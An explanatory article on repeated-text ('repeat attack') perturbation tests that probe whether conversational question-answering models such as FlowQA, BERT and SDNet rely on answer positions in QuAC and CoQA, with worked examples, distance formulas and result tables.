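# Repeated-text tests for positional shortcuts in question answering

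## What is a positional shortcut, and why can a good score hide one?

A repeated-text test checks whether a question-answering model depends on where answers lie in a text. The tester copies parts of the passage and inserts them between the answers. This moves the answers further apart but should not change the passage's meaning, so a model that relies on content should keep its score. *An Empirical Study of Content Understanding in Conversational Question Answering* (Chiang, Ye and Chen, 2020) introduced the method as the "repeat attack".

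A positional shortcut is a learned rule that picks an answer by its position in the text rather than its content. Ordinary test scores can hide it because, on ordinary questions, the rule often picks the same words a careful reader would.

### Answers as stretches of text

In extractive question answering, a model receives a passage and a question and answers by selecting a run of consecutive words from the passage. This run is called the answer span, and it is defined by the positions of its first and last words. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a well-known dataset in this format, contains 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. One of its passages describes precipitation as water that falls under gravity. For the question "What causes precipitation to fall?", the answer span is the single word "gravity".

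*BERT with History Answer Embedding for Conversational Question Answering* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes how a model based on BERT, a language model from 2018, makes the selection. BERT turns each token of the passage (a word or a piece of a word) into a vector Tᵢ. Training adds a "start" vector S, and the probability that token i begins the answer is e^(S·Tᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(S·Tⱼ). Another learned vector is used in the same way to find the end of the answer. The model's output is therefore a pair of positions in the passage, which doesn't show whether the model matched the question to the text or followed a rule about position. *Look at the First Sentence* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2020) showed that even with single questions, models trained on passages whose answers all lay in one particular sentence failed when the answers lay elsewhere.

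The usual grade is the F1 score, which measures word overlap between the predicted and reference answers on a scale from 0 to 100. It ignores punctuation, word order, and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Precision is the share of predicted words that occur in the reference answer, and recall is the share of reference words that occur in the prediction. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R).

In an invented example, a model reads the sentence "Maria Lund opened a small bakery in Bergen" and is asked "What did Lund open?" The reference answer is "a small bakery in Bergen", and the model selects "opened a small bakery". Without the article "a", the reference has four words and the prediction has three. They share two, "small" and "bakery", so precision is 2/3 and recall is 2/4. F1 is 2 × (2/3 × 1/2) / (2/3 + 1/2) = 4/7, or about 57 on the 100-point scale. When several people have written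 reference answers, Rajpurkar and colleagues keep the best match for each question, then average over all the questions. This average does not show how the model found its answers.

### Questions in conversation

Conversational question answering means answering a series of questions about one passage, where later questions may depend on earlier questions and answers. For example, "Where?" makes sense only in the context of the conversation. Two datasets from 2018 dominate the early work, and they differ in ways that matter for positional shortcuts.

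*QuAC* (Choi, He and colleagues, 2018) paired crowd workers as "student" and "teacher". The student saw only the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article and the heading of one of its sections, and asked questions to find out what the section contained. The teacher had the section and replied by selecting a span from it or by declaring that it held no answer, which happened for about a fifth of the questions. On those questions, a model gets full marks for predicting "no answer" and zero for anything else. Students could not copy the section's wording because they had never seen it. About half of their questions asked for something other than a simple fact.

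In *CoQA*, Reddy, Chen and Manning (2018) let both partners read the passage. The answerer highlighted a supporting span, then edited it into a natural reply, so CoQA's answers are free text, often a name, a number or "yes". Extractive models, which choose spans from the passage, can still handle them. In *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC*, Yatskar (2018) estimated from a sample of 50 passages that such a model could reach 97.8 F1 on CoQA if yes/no questions were handled separately. The lengths below come from Choi and colleagues and Reddy and colleagues.

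| | QuAC | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| What the questioner saw | Section heading and the article's first paragraph | The whole passage |
| Form of the answer | A span of at most 30 tokens | Free text, with a supporting span |
| Average answer length | 14.6 tokens | 2.7 words |
| Average passage length | 401 tokens | 271 words |
| Average questions per conversation | 7.2 | 15.2 |

A model for either dataset needs some access to the earlier turns. Reddy and colleagues measured how much people need it, using 300 CoQA questions of only one or two words. People scored 19.9 F1 with no history, 79.8 with just the previous question and answer, and 86.4 with the full history.

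### The previous-answer marker

One way to give a model the history is to paste the earlier questions and answers in front of the current question. Another is to mark the earlier answers inside the passage. This previous-answer marker is an input feature attached to every passage word that indicates whether the word belonged to an earlier answer. FlowQA, a model designed for conversations (Huang, Choi and Yih, 2018), uses a single yes-or-no value as the marker. Qu and colleagues instead trained two vectors for BERT, one for "in an earlier answer" and one for "not in an earlier answer", and added the appropriate one to each token's representation. Under the standard evaluation, the marker shows the correct earlier answers, even where the model got them wrong.

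The marker works well. On QuAC's validation questions, Qu and colleagues' model scored 54.4 F1 without history, 62.0 with earlier questions and answers added as text, and 63.1 with the marker. Huang and colleagues found that marking one previous answer raised FlowQA's score from 59.0 to 64.2 on QuAC, but only from 75.0 to 76.2 on CoQA.

It is less clear why the marker helps, because it shows the model both the words of the earlier answer and their position in the passage. Huang and colleagues attributed the gain to the words. QuAC's open-ended questions often have several valid answers, and the meaning of a follow-up question can depend on which one the teacher chose. That explanation is sensible, and a model that used the marker this way would deserve its score. But the same gain would also appear if the model ignored the words and used only their position, as a good place to start looking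 for the next answer.

### When the next sentence is a good guess

The text near the previous answer is often a good place to look for the next one. Chiang and colleagues measured the answer distance, the number of words between the answers to two consecutive questions. The distance is positive when the later answer is further on in the passage, negative when it is further back, and zero when the two overlap. In both QuAC and CoQA, the distances cluster near zero. Choi and colleagues had already seen the pattern in QuAC, where questioners tend to ask for more about what they have just heard. Choi's team divided each section into 12 equal chunks and found that the next answer was most often in the same chunk as the previous one or in an adjacent chunk. Reddy and colleagues found similarly smooth movement between answers in CoQA. The book *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) describes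 many benchmarks in this field as having "strong local positional bias".

A toy passage of four sentences shows what this does to a score:

*Maria Lund opened a small bakery in Bergen. She sold rye bread and cinnamon buns. In 1990 she moved the business to Oslo. A fire destroyed the shop six years later.*

Suppose each answer is a whole sentence, as most of QuAC's are. A person reads the passage and answers three questions about it. A program answers the same questions by always choosing the sentence after the previous answer, or the first sentence if there is no previous answer.

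| Question | Answer given by both | Why the reader picks it | Why the program picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How did Lund start in business? | Maria Lund opened a small bakery in Bergen. | Opening a bakery is starting a business | No previous answer, so the first sentence |
| What did she sell? | She sold rye bread and cinnamon buns. | It names the goods | It follows the first answer |
| Did the business stay there? | In 1990 she moved the business to Oslo. | It reports a move | It follows the second answer |

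Both score 100. The program has not used a word of any question, and nobody could discover this from its marks.

Location is less useful for finding answers in real conversations. Choi and colleagues tested a positional baseline on QuAC that used the previous answer's chunk and the usual pattern of movement between chunks to choose an answer. It scored 31.8 F1, about twice the 15.7 of a randomly chosen sentence and better than the 21.4 of a method that picked the sentence closest in meaning to the question. But it was far below the 51.8 of a neural model that used the question and passage without any conversation history. As Choi and colleagues noted, location alone is not enough for a model to do well on QuAC.

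The more likely danger is that a model matches the question to the text well enough to rule out implausible sentences, then uses location to choose among the rest. Chiang and colleagues estimated how much location can add in such cases by training models that saw the current question but not the earlier ones, with the words of earlier answers blanked out of the passage. The positions of those answers were the only information left from the conversation. On QuAC, FlowQA scored 54.1 with no history, 62.4 with these positions and 64.4 with the full history, while BERT scored 55.3, 62.2 and 63.6. The positions alone therefore gave these models about four fifths of the gain from the full history. On CoQA, the share for FlowQA was about three fifths.

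This is strong evidence about the datasets but weaker evidence about any model trained in the normal way. The models in the experiment had only positions to learn from, whereas a model given the full history might get a similar score by reading it.

### Changing the cue and keeping the answer

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions. In its simplest example, which also involves location, the researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, a star stood at the top right or bottom left, and a moon at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing when the researchers changed the arrangement,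 because it had learned the locations and not the shapes. Only test data on which the location rule and the shape rule disagree can reveal this, because both rules correctly label every picture with the original arrangement.

A perturbation test creates such data on purpose. The tester changes the suspected cue, keeps the correct answer the same, and checks whether the model's answer changes. In the toy passage, inserting "Her brother painted the sign" after the first sentence leaves all three correct answers unchanged, and a reader would still give them. The program, however, now answers the question about what Lund sold with the inserted sentence, which shares no word with the correct answer and scores zero. It still answers the last question correctly because the evaluation supplies the correct previous answer. Its average score drops from 100 to 67.

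Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, show why the edit is useful even when the pattern in the data is already clear. They studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In MNLI, a widely used training set for this task, the odds of the contradiction label are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present, but a model trained on MNLI may or may not use the word. To find out, they had a language model rewrite examples to remove a cue while keeping the relation between the sentences the same. A program confirmed that the cue was gone, and another language model checked the meaning. Ravuru and Srivastava then compared the classifier's probability for the associated label before and after the edit. They confirmed nine of ten suspected cues for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, a related model trained on the same data, so two models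 can differ in whether they depend on the same pattern.

This inference requires the correct answer to stay the same after the edit. If a change that preserves meaning alters a model's answers, the model must be sensitive to something in the edit that should not have mattered. That may not be the cue the tester had in mind, since even one added sentence also makes the passage longer and gives the model another wrong answer to choose. If the model's answers don't change, it has passed only for the cue tested.

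In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) warn against reading too much into a steady score. Unlike repeated-text tests, theirs removed information that people need, for example by deleting every noun from the sentence pairs, so a steady score looks suspicious. They tested eight current language models alongside older fine-tuned ones. Every system that answered without first reasoning kept 36 to 72 percent of its above-chance performance on MNLI, but only 14 to 29 percent on ANLI, whose writers had set out to fool strong models. The difference came largely from cues that survived the deletion in MNLI.

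A drop in score can also mislead. With nouns removed from the MNLI items, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87 percent of them. By raw accuracy, it seemed to have kept only 22 percent of its above-chance performance, but the figure was 49 percent after Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for the model's bias towards that label.

To test the effect of answer distance, a tester needs an edit that moves the answers apart and changes as little else as possible. Chiang and colleagues repeated sentences from the passage, reasoning that a repeated sentence adds no new facts.

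## How does inserting repeated text change the distance between answers?

Inserting repeated text increases the distance between two answers by the total length of the copies that land between them. Copies inserted elsewhere don't change the distance.

### The procedure

The repeated-text test that Chiang and colleagues designed has six steps:

1. Train a model on the ordinary, unaltered training data.
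2. Take a conversation from the validation data and find the answer to each question in the passage.
3. Copy some text for each answer. In QuAC, copy the answer span itself. In CoQA, copy the whole sentence that contains the answer.
4. Insert the copies between the answers. In all the printed examples, a copy comes directly after the text it repeats.
5. Keep the previous-answer marker on the original words only, so that the copies look like ordinary passage text.
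6. Ask the model the same questions about the altered passage, and compare its F1 score with its score on the original.

The copying rule differs between the datasets because their answers differ in length. Most QuAC answers are about as long as a sentence, so copying the answer adds enough distance. CoQA's answers are too short for this. In a story about a kitten, copying only the answer "white" would produce "a little white white kitten" and add one word of distance. Many CoQA answers also don't appear word for word in the passage, so they can't be copied from it. Reddy and colleagues found that 33.2 percent of the answers did not match any part of the passage, even ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and most of these were "yes" or "no". The evidence that CoQA's answerers highlighted still links these answers to a location in the passage.

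The altered passages are for testing only. A model trained on them could get used to the wider spacing. It could also learn a new shortcut, because the tester alters each passage once for the whole conversation. When the model gets the first question, the passage already contains copies of the later answers, and repeated text is a strong hint that a question will be about it. A model trained on normal passages has had no chance to learn this shortcut.

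The toy passage about Maria Lund's bakery shows how the test catches a positional shortcut. With copies of its three answers, it becomes:

*Maria Lund opened a small bakery in Bergen. Maria Lund opened a small bakery in Bergen. She sold rye bread and cinnamon buns. In 1990 she moved the business to Oslo. A fire destroyed the shop six years later.*

A person would find the repetition odd but would give the same three answers. The program that always chooses the sentence after the previous answer still gets the first question right. It answers the second question with the copy of the first answer, which scores 0. It answers the third with the copy of the second answer, which scores 14 because it shares the word "she" with the correct answer. Its average score falls from 100 to 38.

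### A formula for the new distance

Number the words of the original passage from the beginning. Let the previous answer run from word s₁ to word e₁, and the current answer from word s₂ to word e₂. The answer distance d is then:

- d = s₂ − e₁ − 1 if the current answer comes later in the passage
- d = −(s₁ − e₂ − 1) if it comes earlier
- d = 0 if the two answers overlap

This matches the slides in which Chiang and colleagues presented the work. In their example, from a passage on the philosopher John Rawls, only the word "which" separates two answers, and they give the distance as one word. By this count, adjacent answers have a distance of zero, as do overlapping ones.

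Now let C(w) be the number of copied words that the tester inserts before word w. Word w moves from position w to position w + C(w). If the current answer comes later, the new distance is

d′ = (s₂ + C(s₂)) − (e₁ + C(e₁)) − 1 = d + C(s₂) − C(e₁).

The difference C(s₂) − C(e₁) is the number of copied words between the two answers. If the current answer comes earlier, the same steps give d′ = d − (C(s₁) − C(e₂)), so a negative distance becomes more negative. Both formulas assume that no copy lands inside an answer. A copy could land inside one in QuAC if two answers partly overlap, and Chiang and colleagues do not describe how they handled such cases.

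Each answer's copy comes right after it, so the copy of the previous answer falls in the gap when the conversation moves forward, and the copy of the current answer does when it moves back. Suppose someone asks about Lund's move to Oslo and then about how Lund started in business. In the original passage, the seven words about bread and buns separate the two answers, so the distance is −7. In the altered passage, the copies of the bakery sentence (eight words) and the bread sentence (seven) also fall in the gap, so the distance is −22.

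### Worked examples from the datasets

The main QuAC example comes from a passage about the actor Gary Oldman. The first question asks about his comeback role, and the answer is a sentence about his return to prominence in 2004 as Sirius Black in the Harry Potter films. The next question asks whether there are any other interesting aspects. Its answer, about his role in *Batman Begins* the following year, starts immediately after the first answer, so the distance between them is zero. The tester then inserts a copy of the first answer after the original. The copy is 24 words long, so the distance becomes 24.

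In another QuAC passage, about a man named Gardner and his views on the paranormal, the two answers start out further apart. The fifth answer begins partway through a sentence, 15 words after the fourth ends. Inserting a copy of the fourth answer adds 19 words, which increases the distance to 34. These numbers depend on which reference answer the tester uses. Another acceptable answer to the fifth question begins at the start of that sentence, which would make the distance zero before the insertion and 19 words after it.

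In the CoQA example, a children's story, a copy of the opening sentence separates one pair of answers but not another. The story opens "Once upon a time, in a barn near a farm house", and the same sentence introduces the "little white kitten named Cotton". The first question asks what color Cotton was (white), the second where she lived (in a barn), and the third whether she lived alone. The first two answers are both in the opening sentence, and the second comes eight words before the first, so the distance is −8. The copy goes after the whole sentence, not between these answers, so the distance stays at −8.

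The third answer, "Cotton wasn't alone", comes two sentences later. In the original story, 32 words separate it from "in a barn": the last 12 words of the opening sentence, a second sentence of 19 words, and the word "But". The copied sentence adds 19 words, so the distance grows to 51. Chiang and colleagues inserted only one copy of the opening sentence, although it contains two answers.

| Passage | Answers | Distance before | Copied words in between | Distance after |
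|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rawls (QuAC format) | 1 to 2 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Oldman (QuAC) | 1 to 2 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| Gardner (QuAC) | 4 to 5 | 15 | 19 | 34 |
| Kitten (CoQA) | 1 to 2 | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| Kitten (CoQA) | 2 to 3 | 32 | 19 | 51 |

Inserting repeated text therefore greatly changes the distance between answers that follow one another sentence by sentence, which is the pattern a positional shortcut would exploit. The distance changes little or not at all when a question returns to the same sentence in CoQA, or to the same answer in QuAC.

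### The distances across the whole dataset

Chiang and colleagues plotted the distances for all the questions before and after the insertion, in bins five words wide. After the insertion, the peak around zero is flatter and the distribution is, in their words, "much smoother". The vertical axis runs up to 35 percent of questions in the first plot and 14 percent in the second, which gives a rough idea of how far the peak fell.

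By the formula, the peak spreads out because each answer moves by the length of the answer before it, and these lengths vary a lot. Answers that were all zero to five words from the previous one end up scattered over many bins. If every copy had the same length, these answers would shift together to a new distance, and a model could still find them with a slightly different rule.

### What exactly gets copied

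The printed examples do not fully follow the written rule. The rule calls for copying all 17 words of the answer about *Batman Begins*, but the inserted copy in the conference paper starts at "starred as James Gordon" and has only 13. The poster by Chiang and colleagues has the same 13-word copy. In their preprint, the copy is only the last five words of the answer. The distance to the next answer in the passage would grow by 17, 13 or 5 words, depending on which version is right.

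The Gardner passage also differs between versions. *Investigating Language Understanding in Arithmetic Reasoning and Conversation Modeling* (Chiang, 2020), a master's thesis that includes the same experiments, contains a full copy of the 24-word fifth answer. The preprint has two consecutive fragments of that answer, one of 13 words and one of 6, and both end where the full answer ends.

The copies may have come from different reference answers. Choi and colleagues collected four additional answers for each question in QuAC's evaluation data, for a total of five, and people often chose spans with different starting points. A program that copied a shorter reference, or several references one after another, would produce fragments like these. This is only a guess, but it fits the Gardner passage, where at least one other person chose a different span for the fifth question.

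Chiang and colleagues released their code and data, so others can repeat the test without inferring the copying rule from the printed examples. One command downloads the original datasets and the altered versions, which are named `val_v0.2-attack.json` for QuAC and `dev-attack.json` for CoQA. Each dataset also has its own script, `attack_quac.py` or `attack_coqa.py`, which takes an input file and writes an altered one. The instructions give the commands but do not explain the copying rule. Anyone comparing a new model with the published results should use the released files and measure the distances in them instead of assuming one full copy per answer.

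### What else the insertion changes

Besides the answer distance, inserting copies changes at least three things about the model's input.

Inserting repeated text makes the passage longer. Choi and colleagues report that sections in QuAC's development set average 440 tokens, with 7.4 questions per conversation and 12.3 tokens per answer. A fifth of the questions are unanswerable, so they have no answer to copy. Copying each remaining answer once would add roughly 70 tokens, or about a sixth of the section's length. The effect on CoQA could be much larger. Its passages average 271 words, which is only about 14 sentences if all are as long as the opening of the kitten story. With 15 questions per conversation, a tester could copy most of the sentences and nearly double the passage's length.

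Each inserted copy also moves all the words after it to later absolute positions, and these shifts add up. Two answers late in the passage can therefore move even if the distance between them stays the same. Of the two QuAC models, BERT adds a vector to each token that encodes its position, so a word's representation changes when the word moves. FlowQA uses a recurrent network, which processes the words one after another in both directions, so information has more steps to travel between two answers when text is inserted between them.

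Finally, the insertion puts an unmarked copy of the previous answer exactly where a model using a positional shortcut would select its answer. In the Oldman passage, the correct answer to the next question originally came right after the marked answer. After the insertion, the copy comes there instead, and both FlowQA and BERT wrongly chose it. The test therefore always combines a longer distance to the correct answer with a new wrong candidate in its old place.

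Copies of the current answer are less of a problem, because F1 compares words regardless of where they came from. A model that selects a full copy of the correct answer gets full marks, and one that selects the 13-word copy of the *Batman Begins* answer scores about 90 against the full 17-word reference.

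## What did the test find on QuAC and CoQA?

Chiang and colleagues published the first results of the repeated-text test in 2020. On QuAC, the inserted copies cut FlowQA's score from 64.4 to 53.3 F1 and BERT's from 63.6 to 55.3. The same models lost only 2.4 and 1.5 points when trained without the previous-answer marker. On CoQA, every model lost between 4.4 and 4.9 points, with or without the marker. These results are good evidence that the QuAC models depended on the marker, but they show no such dependence on CoQA.

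All the models date from 2018 and 2019 and are tiny by today's standards, so the results don't carry over directly to current systems.

### The three models

Chiang and colleagues tested FlowQA on both datasets, BERT only on QuAC, and SDNet only on CoQA. These were the only suitable models with public code at the time. All three extend designs for single questions, but they differ in how they receive the earlier turns of the conversation.

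FlowQA computes a new vector for every passage word at each question, alternating between two kinds of step. One runs along the passage and adds information from neighbouring words to each word's vector. The other runs along the conversation and combines a word's vector for the current question with the same word's vectors for earlier questions. In the bakery passage, the vector for "Oslo" at the third question would therefore contain information from the first two. When Huang and colleagues removed the steps that run along the conversation, the score fell from 64.2 to 62.1 on QuAC and from 76.2 to 72.5 on CoQA. FlowQA also has the yes-no marker.

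For BERT, Chiang and colleagues put the earlier questions, but not their answers, before the current question and also used the previous-answer marker. Without the marker, the earlier questions are this model's only clue to the earlier answers.

SDNet (Zhu, Zeng and Huang, 2018) puts the text of earlier questions and answers before the current question. On CoQA's development set, it scored 69.4 F1 with no history, 76.7 with one earlier round, 78.0 with two and 77.4 with three. It uses BERT's word vectors but keeps BERT's weights fixed during training. The original design has no previous-answer marker, so Chiang and colleagues added one by giving each passage word a single extra number.

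They trained every model three times in each setting, with a different random seed each time. The seed determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights, so the spread between the three scores gives an idea of how much they vary by chance. Their scores on ordinary passages are close to other researchers'. On QuAC, their FlowQA without the marker scored 59.3, against 59.0 for Huang and colleagues, and their BERT with the marker scored 63.6, against 63.1 for the very similar model that Qu and colleagues built. On CoQA, their SDNet without the marker scored 75.7, below the 78.0 in the original work, but the released code uses a smaller version of BERT, and Zhu and colleagues got 75.4 with a BERT of that size.

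### Scores with and without the copies

The main comparison is between each full model and its position-blind control, the same model trained without the previous-answer marker. The scores below are means over the three runs on the validation data, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Model and dataset | Trained with the marker? | Original passages | With copies | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
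| FlowQA on QuAC | Yes | 64.4 (0.30) | 53.3 (0.75) | 11.1 |
| FlowQA on QuAC | No (control) | 59.3 (0.37) | 56.9 (0.37) | 2.4 |
| BERT on QuAC | Yes | 63.6 (0.16) | 55.3 (0.74) | 8.3 |
| BERT on QuAC | No (control) | 58.0 (0.18) | 56.5 (0.22) | 1.5 |
| FlowQA on CoQA | Yes | 76.9 (0.22) | 72.0 (0.20) | 4.9 |
| FlowQA on CoQA | No (control) | 76.8 (0.42) | 72.4 (0.24) | 4.4 |
| SDNet on CoQA | Yes | 76.4 (0.31) | 71.8 (0.48) | 4.6 |
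| SDNet on CoQA | No (control) | 75.7 (0.76) | 70.9 (0.10) | 4.8 |

The controls are necessary because the copies could hurt any model, for instance by making the passage longer. Subtracting the control's fall from the full model's fall gives the excess fall:

- FlowQA on QuAC: 11.1 − 2.4 = 8.7
- BERT on QuAC: 8.3 − 1.5 = 6.8
- FlowQA on CoQA: 4.9 − 4.4 = 0.5
- SDNet on CoQA: 4.6 − 4.8 = −0.2

Random variation between training runs can't explain the QuAC results. If the runs are independent, the standard deviations give a standard error of about 0.6 points for FlowQA's excess fall and 0.5 for BERT's. Both falls are more than ten times their standard errors. The two CoQA figures are close enough to zero that they could be noise.

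The excess fall can also be read as a change in the marker's effect. On the original QuAC passages, the marker raised FlowQA's score by 5.1 points and BERT's by 5.6. On the altered passages, it lowered their scores by 3.6 and 1.2 points, respectively. The marked words were the same in both cases, because the copies carry no mark, so a model that used the marker to read the earlier answer should have kept most of the benefit.

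Chiang and colleagues also compared the altered-passage scores with those of models trained with no conversation history, which scored 54.1 (FlowQA) and 55.3 (BERT) on the original passages. The models with history scored nearly the same on the altered passages, 53.3 and 55.3, so the copies seem to have removed most of what these models gained from the conversation. They probably didn't remove all of it, because the models without history would probably have lost a point or two on the altered passages as well.

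An average fall of 11 points can hide large failures on individual questions. In the Gary Oldman passage, FlowQA's F1 on the second question fell 63 points, from 83 to 20. If every failure were that large and the other scores stayed the same, failures on about 18 percent of the questions would account for the whole average fall.

The CoQA result is harder to interpret. Even on the original passages, the marker added only 0.1 points for FlowQA and 0.7 for SDNet, so adding copies could remove little of its benefit. The position-blind controls also lack only the marker. SDNet still has the earlier answers as text and could match them to the passage. FlowQA still has its word-by-word memory of earlier questions. Huang and colleagues plotted how this memory changed during a CoQA conversation about a girl's summer holiday, and the largest changes tended to be at the words the conversation had just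 turned to. A position-blind FlowQA may therefore still have some information about which part of the passage the conversation has reached. An excess fall near zero shows that the marker did not make the CoQA models more fragile, but they could still be using other information about location.

The common loss of 4 to 5 points on CoQA also remains unexplained. The QuAC controls lost at most about half as much. One plausible reason is that the copies lengthen CoQA's passages far more than QuAC's. Chiang and colleagues left open whether the CoQA models understand the conversation.

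### Which questions suffered most

After each answer in QuAC, the teacher advised the student to follow up on it, perhaps follow up, or move on. Chiang and colleagues used this advice to separate follow-up questions from the rest. They expected follow-ups to depend more on the conversation, and so to need more understanding of it. On the original passages, both models did about equally well on the two groups. With the copies in place, the losses on follow-ups were twice as large as on the other questions.

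| Model | Questions | Original passages | With copies | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowQA | Follow-up | 64.0 | 49.5 | 14.6 |
| FlowQA | Other | 64.8 | 57.6 | 7.2 |
| BERT | Follow-up | 63.4 | 52.4 | 11.0 |
| BERT | Other | 64.0 | 58.5 | 5.5 |

(FlowQA's first fall is 14.6 and not 14.5 because of rounding.)

Judging by the overall averages, slightly more than half of the questions were follow-ups, so follow-ups account for about 70 percent of each model's total loss.

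The direction of the result makes sense if the models used location. Someone who follows up on an answer usually wants more about the same thing, and a Wikipedia article usually has that in the next sentence or two. Choi and colleagues found a hint of this in 2018. Their model with history did at least as well as an average person 6 percentage points more often when the teacher had advised following up, but their model without history showed no such difference. They attributed this to the location of the previous answer, which only the model with history could use.

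Still, the label is a rough guide, because it records the teacher's advice, which the student could ignore. Chiang and colleagues reported the split only for the full models, not for the controls, so we can't tell whether copies also do more harm on follow-ups when a model has no marker.

Chiang and colleagues plotted average F1 against the distance between each answer and the previous one, before and after inserting the copies. They left out questions with no answer. On QuAC, both FlowQA and BERT were most accurate when the two answers were close together. The copies lowered F1 most on those questions and less on questions with distant answers.

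The first half of that finding would not prove much alone. Choi and colleagues had already seen their models' scores drop as the next answer moved further away, but agreement between people dropped too, though less steeply. A distant answer often means that the student has changed the subject, and such questions may be harder. The damage from the copies is stronger evidence. Looking just after the previous answer works only when the next answer is near, so the copies can disrupt that strategy only there. When the answer is distant, the model must already have been finding the right sentence in some other way, or failing to find it.

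Chiang's curves for CoQA look different, with about the same loss at every distance for both FlowQA and SDNet. This fits a general disturbance better than a positional shortcut. When two CoQA answers come from the same sentence, as in the kitten story, the insertion doesn't change the distance between them, so a model sensitive only to distance should have done better on such questions.

### What the models chose instead

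To see how the models went wrong, Chiang and colleagues looked at QuAC questions that a model answered well on the original passage but badly on the altered one. FlowQA tended to pick the text right after the marked answer, where the copy now was. BERT was more erratic, and often gave a much less plausible answer or replied that there was no answer.

Both models made the same mistake in the Oldman passage, but they failed in different ways in the passage about Gardner and the paranormal. The question was whether Gardner had made any other related statement. On the original passage, FlowQA scored 94 and BERT scored 100. With the copies inserted, FlowQA gave Gardner's previous statement again and scored 21, while BERT predicted "no answer" and scored zero.

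Chiang and colleagues suggest that BERT had specialised in searching near the previous answer and had no other way to find the answer when the sentence there was wrong. This is plausible, and would mean that BERT compared the nearby text with the question and rejected the copy. A model that never compared the two would have had no basis for rejecting it. But the evidence is a few printed examples and a general description, with no count of how often each kind of error occurred.

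BERT's tendency to reply "no answer" may also inflate its average score. If the copies made BERT give this reply more often, it would have gained points on some of QuAC's unanswerable questions. The overall drop of 8.3 points could therefore understate how much its score fell on questions that have answers.

### Four companion tests

Chiang and colleagues did not rely on repeated text alone. They ran four other experiments to find out whether the models used the words of earlier answers or only their positions. Two of them changed what the models saw in both training and testing:

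- **Positions only.** The model sees where the earlier answers were, but not their words or the earlier questions.
- **No history.** The model sees only the passage and the current question.

The other two left training alone and took something away from the finished model:

- **Answer text hidden.** Zeros replace the words of earlier answers in the test passages, while the marker still shows where they were. For FlowQA, the testers also reset the memory attached to those words.
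- **Marker removed.** The words stay, but nothing marks them as earlier answers.

| Model | Full | Positions only | No history | Answer text hidden | Marker removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowQA on QuAC | 64.4 | 62.4 | 54.1 | 60.5 | 48.1 |
| BERT on QuAC | 63.6 | 62.2 | 55.3 | 52.6 | 54.9 |
| FlowQA on CoQA | 76.9 | 71.5 | 63.4 | 71.2 | 76.7 |
| SDNet on CoQA | 76.4 | 74.0 | 68.3 | 73.5 | 73.7 |

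Chiang and colleagues reasoned that if a good score requires understanding what was said, a model given only positions should do no better than one given no history. The model given positions did far better on both datasets. On CoQA, SDNet got 70 percent of the benefit of the full history from positions alone, a somewhat larger share than FlowQA did.

The argument is stronger for QuAC than for CoQA. Blanking a sentence-long QuAC answer leaves no way to reconstruct it, but a CoQA answer is often only a word or two, and the words around it still reveal quite a lot about the topic. If zeros replace only "white" in the kitten story, the input still shows that the previous question was about a word between "a little" and "kitten named Cotton". Some of the apparent benefit of position on CoQA may therefore come from the visible words around the blank.

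Removing the marker from a trained FlowQA lowered its QuAC score by 16.3 points, to 48.1. That is 6 points below a FlowQA trained without any history, even though the model still had the earlier questions and its own memory of them. Hiding the text of the earlier answers lowered the score by only 3.9 points. On CoQA, the same architecture lost 5.7 points without the text but only 0.2 without the marker.

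This contrast is some of the best evidence in the study because the model design is the same and only the data differ. FlowQA evidently learned to depend on the marker when trained on QuAC but not when trained on CoQA. Chiang and colleagues suggest that CoQA's short answers are easier to find from a single sentence, and a test with shuffled sentences partly supports this.

The score of 48.1 may exaggerate the dependence, however. During training, a passage with no marked words usually means that the conversation has just begun, and Choi and colleagues found that early answers are mostly near the start of the section. A model could learn to choose answers from there whenever the marks are missing. Removing the marks in the middle of a conversation would then send the model to the wrong part of the passage, as well as withholding a clue. Chiang and colleagues did not check for this, but it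 would help explain why FlowQA scored below a model with no history.

### The puzzle in BERT's results

BERT's results seem to conflict on how much the words of earlier answers matter. Trained with only the positions of those answers, it scored 62.2, 1.4 points below the full model. But hiding the words from the full model at test time lowered its score by 11.0 points to 52.6, below the model with no history.

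This is partly because the two experiments measure different things. Training a model on positions alone shows how well it can do without the words. Hiding the words at test time shows how much a particular trained model relies on them. The two results can differ widely if words and positions carry much the same information, because a model that has both may rely on either.

The benefits of giving a model the text of earlier answers and giving it their positions probably overlap. Qu and colleagues gave BERT the earlier answers as pasted text, without earlier questions or a marker, and its score on QuAC rose from 54.4 to 61.8. Chiang and colleagues found that positions alone raised BERT from 55.3 to 62.2. Each source added about 7 points on its own, but the full models in the two studies gained only 8 or 9 points from history. Some overlap is expected because a model that has the text of an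 earlier answer can find the same words in the passage and so recover their position.

The other part of the explanation is that the blanks themselves may hurt performance, since the model was never trained on passages with long runs of zeros. Chiang and colleagues also hid the earlier answers from the position-blind controls, so those controls can be used to estimate this effect.

| Model | Fall with answer text hidden | Fall of position-blind control | Difference |
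|---|---|---|---|
| FlowQA on QuAC | 3.9 | 4.3 | −0.4 |
| BERT on QuAC | 11.0 | 7.9 | 3.1 |
| FlowQA on CoQA | 5.7 | 8.6 | −2.9 |
| SDNet on CoQA | 2.9 | 0.1 | 2.8 |

The position-blind BERT lost 7.9 points, although nothing in its input marked the hidden words as earlier answers. At most, it could have inferred some of those answers from the earlier questions. Most of its loss probably came from the gaps in the passage. A gap can remove context needed to answer the current question, and it can hide part of the correct answer when that answer overlaps an earlier one.

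If the gaps hurt the full BERT equally, only about 3.1 of the 11 points it lost came from hiding the text of answers it knew were earlier answers. That figure has a standard error of about 1 point, because the scores with hidden text varied a lot between training runs. A loss of that size is then not clearly different from the 1.4 points that BERT lost when trained with positions only, and most of the conflict disappears.

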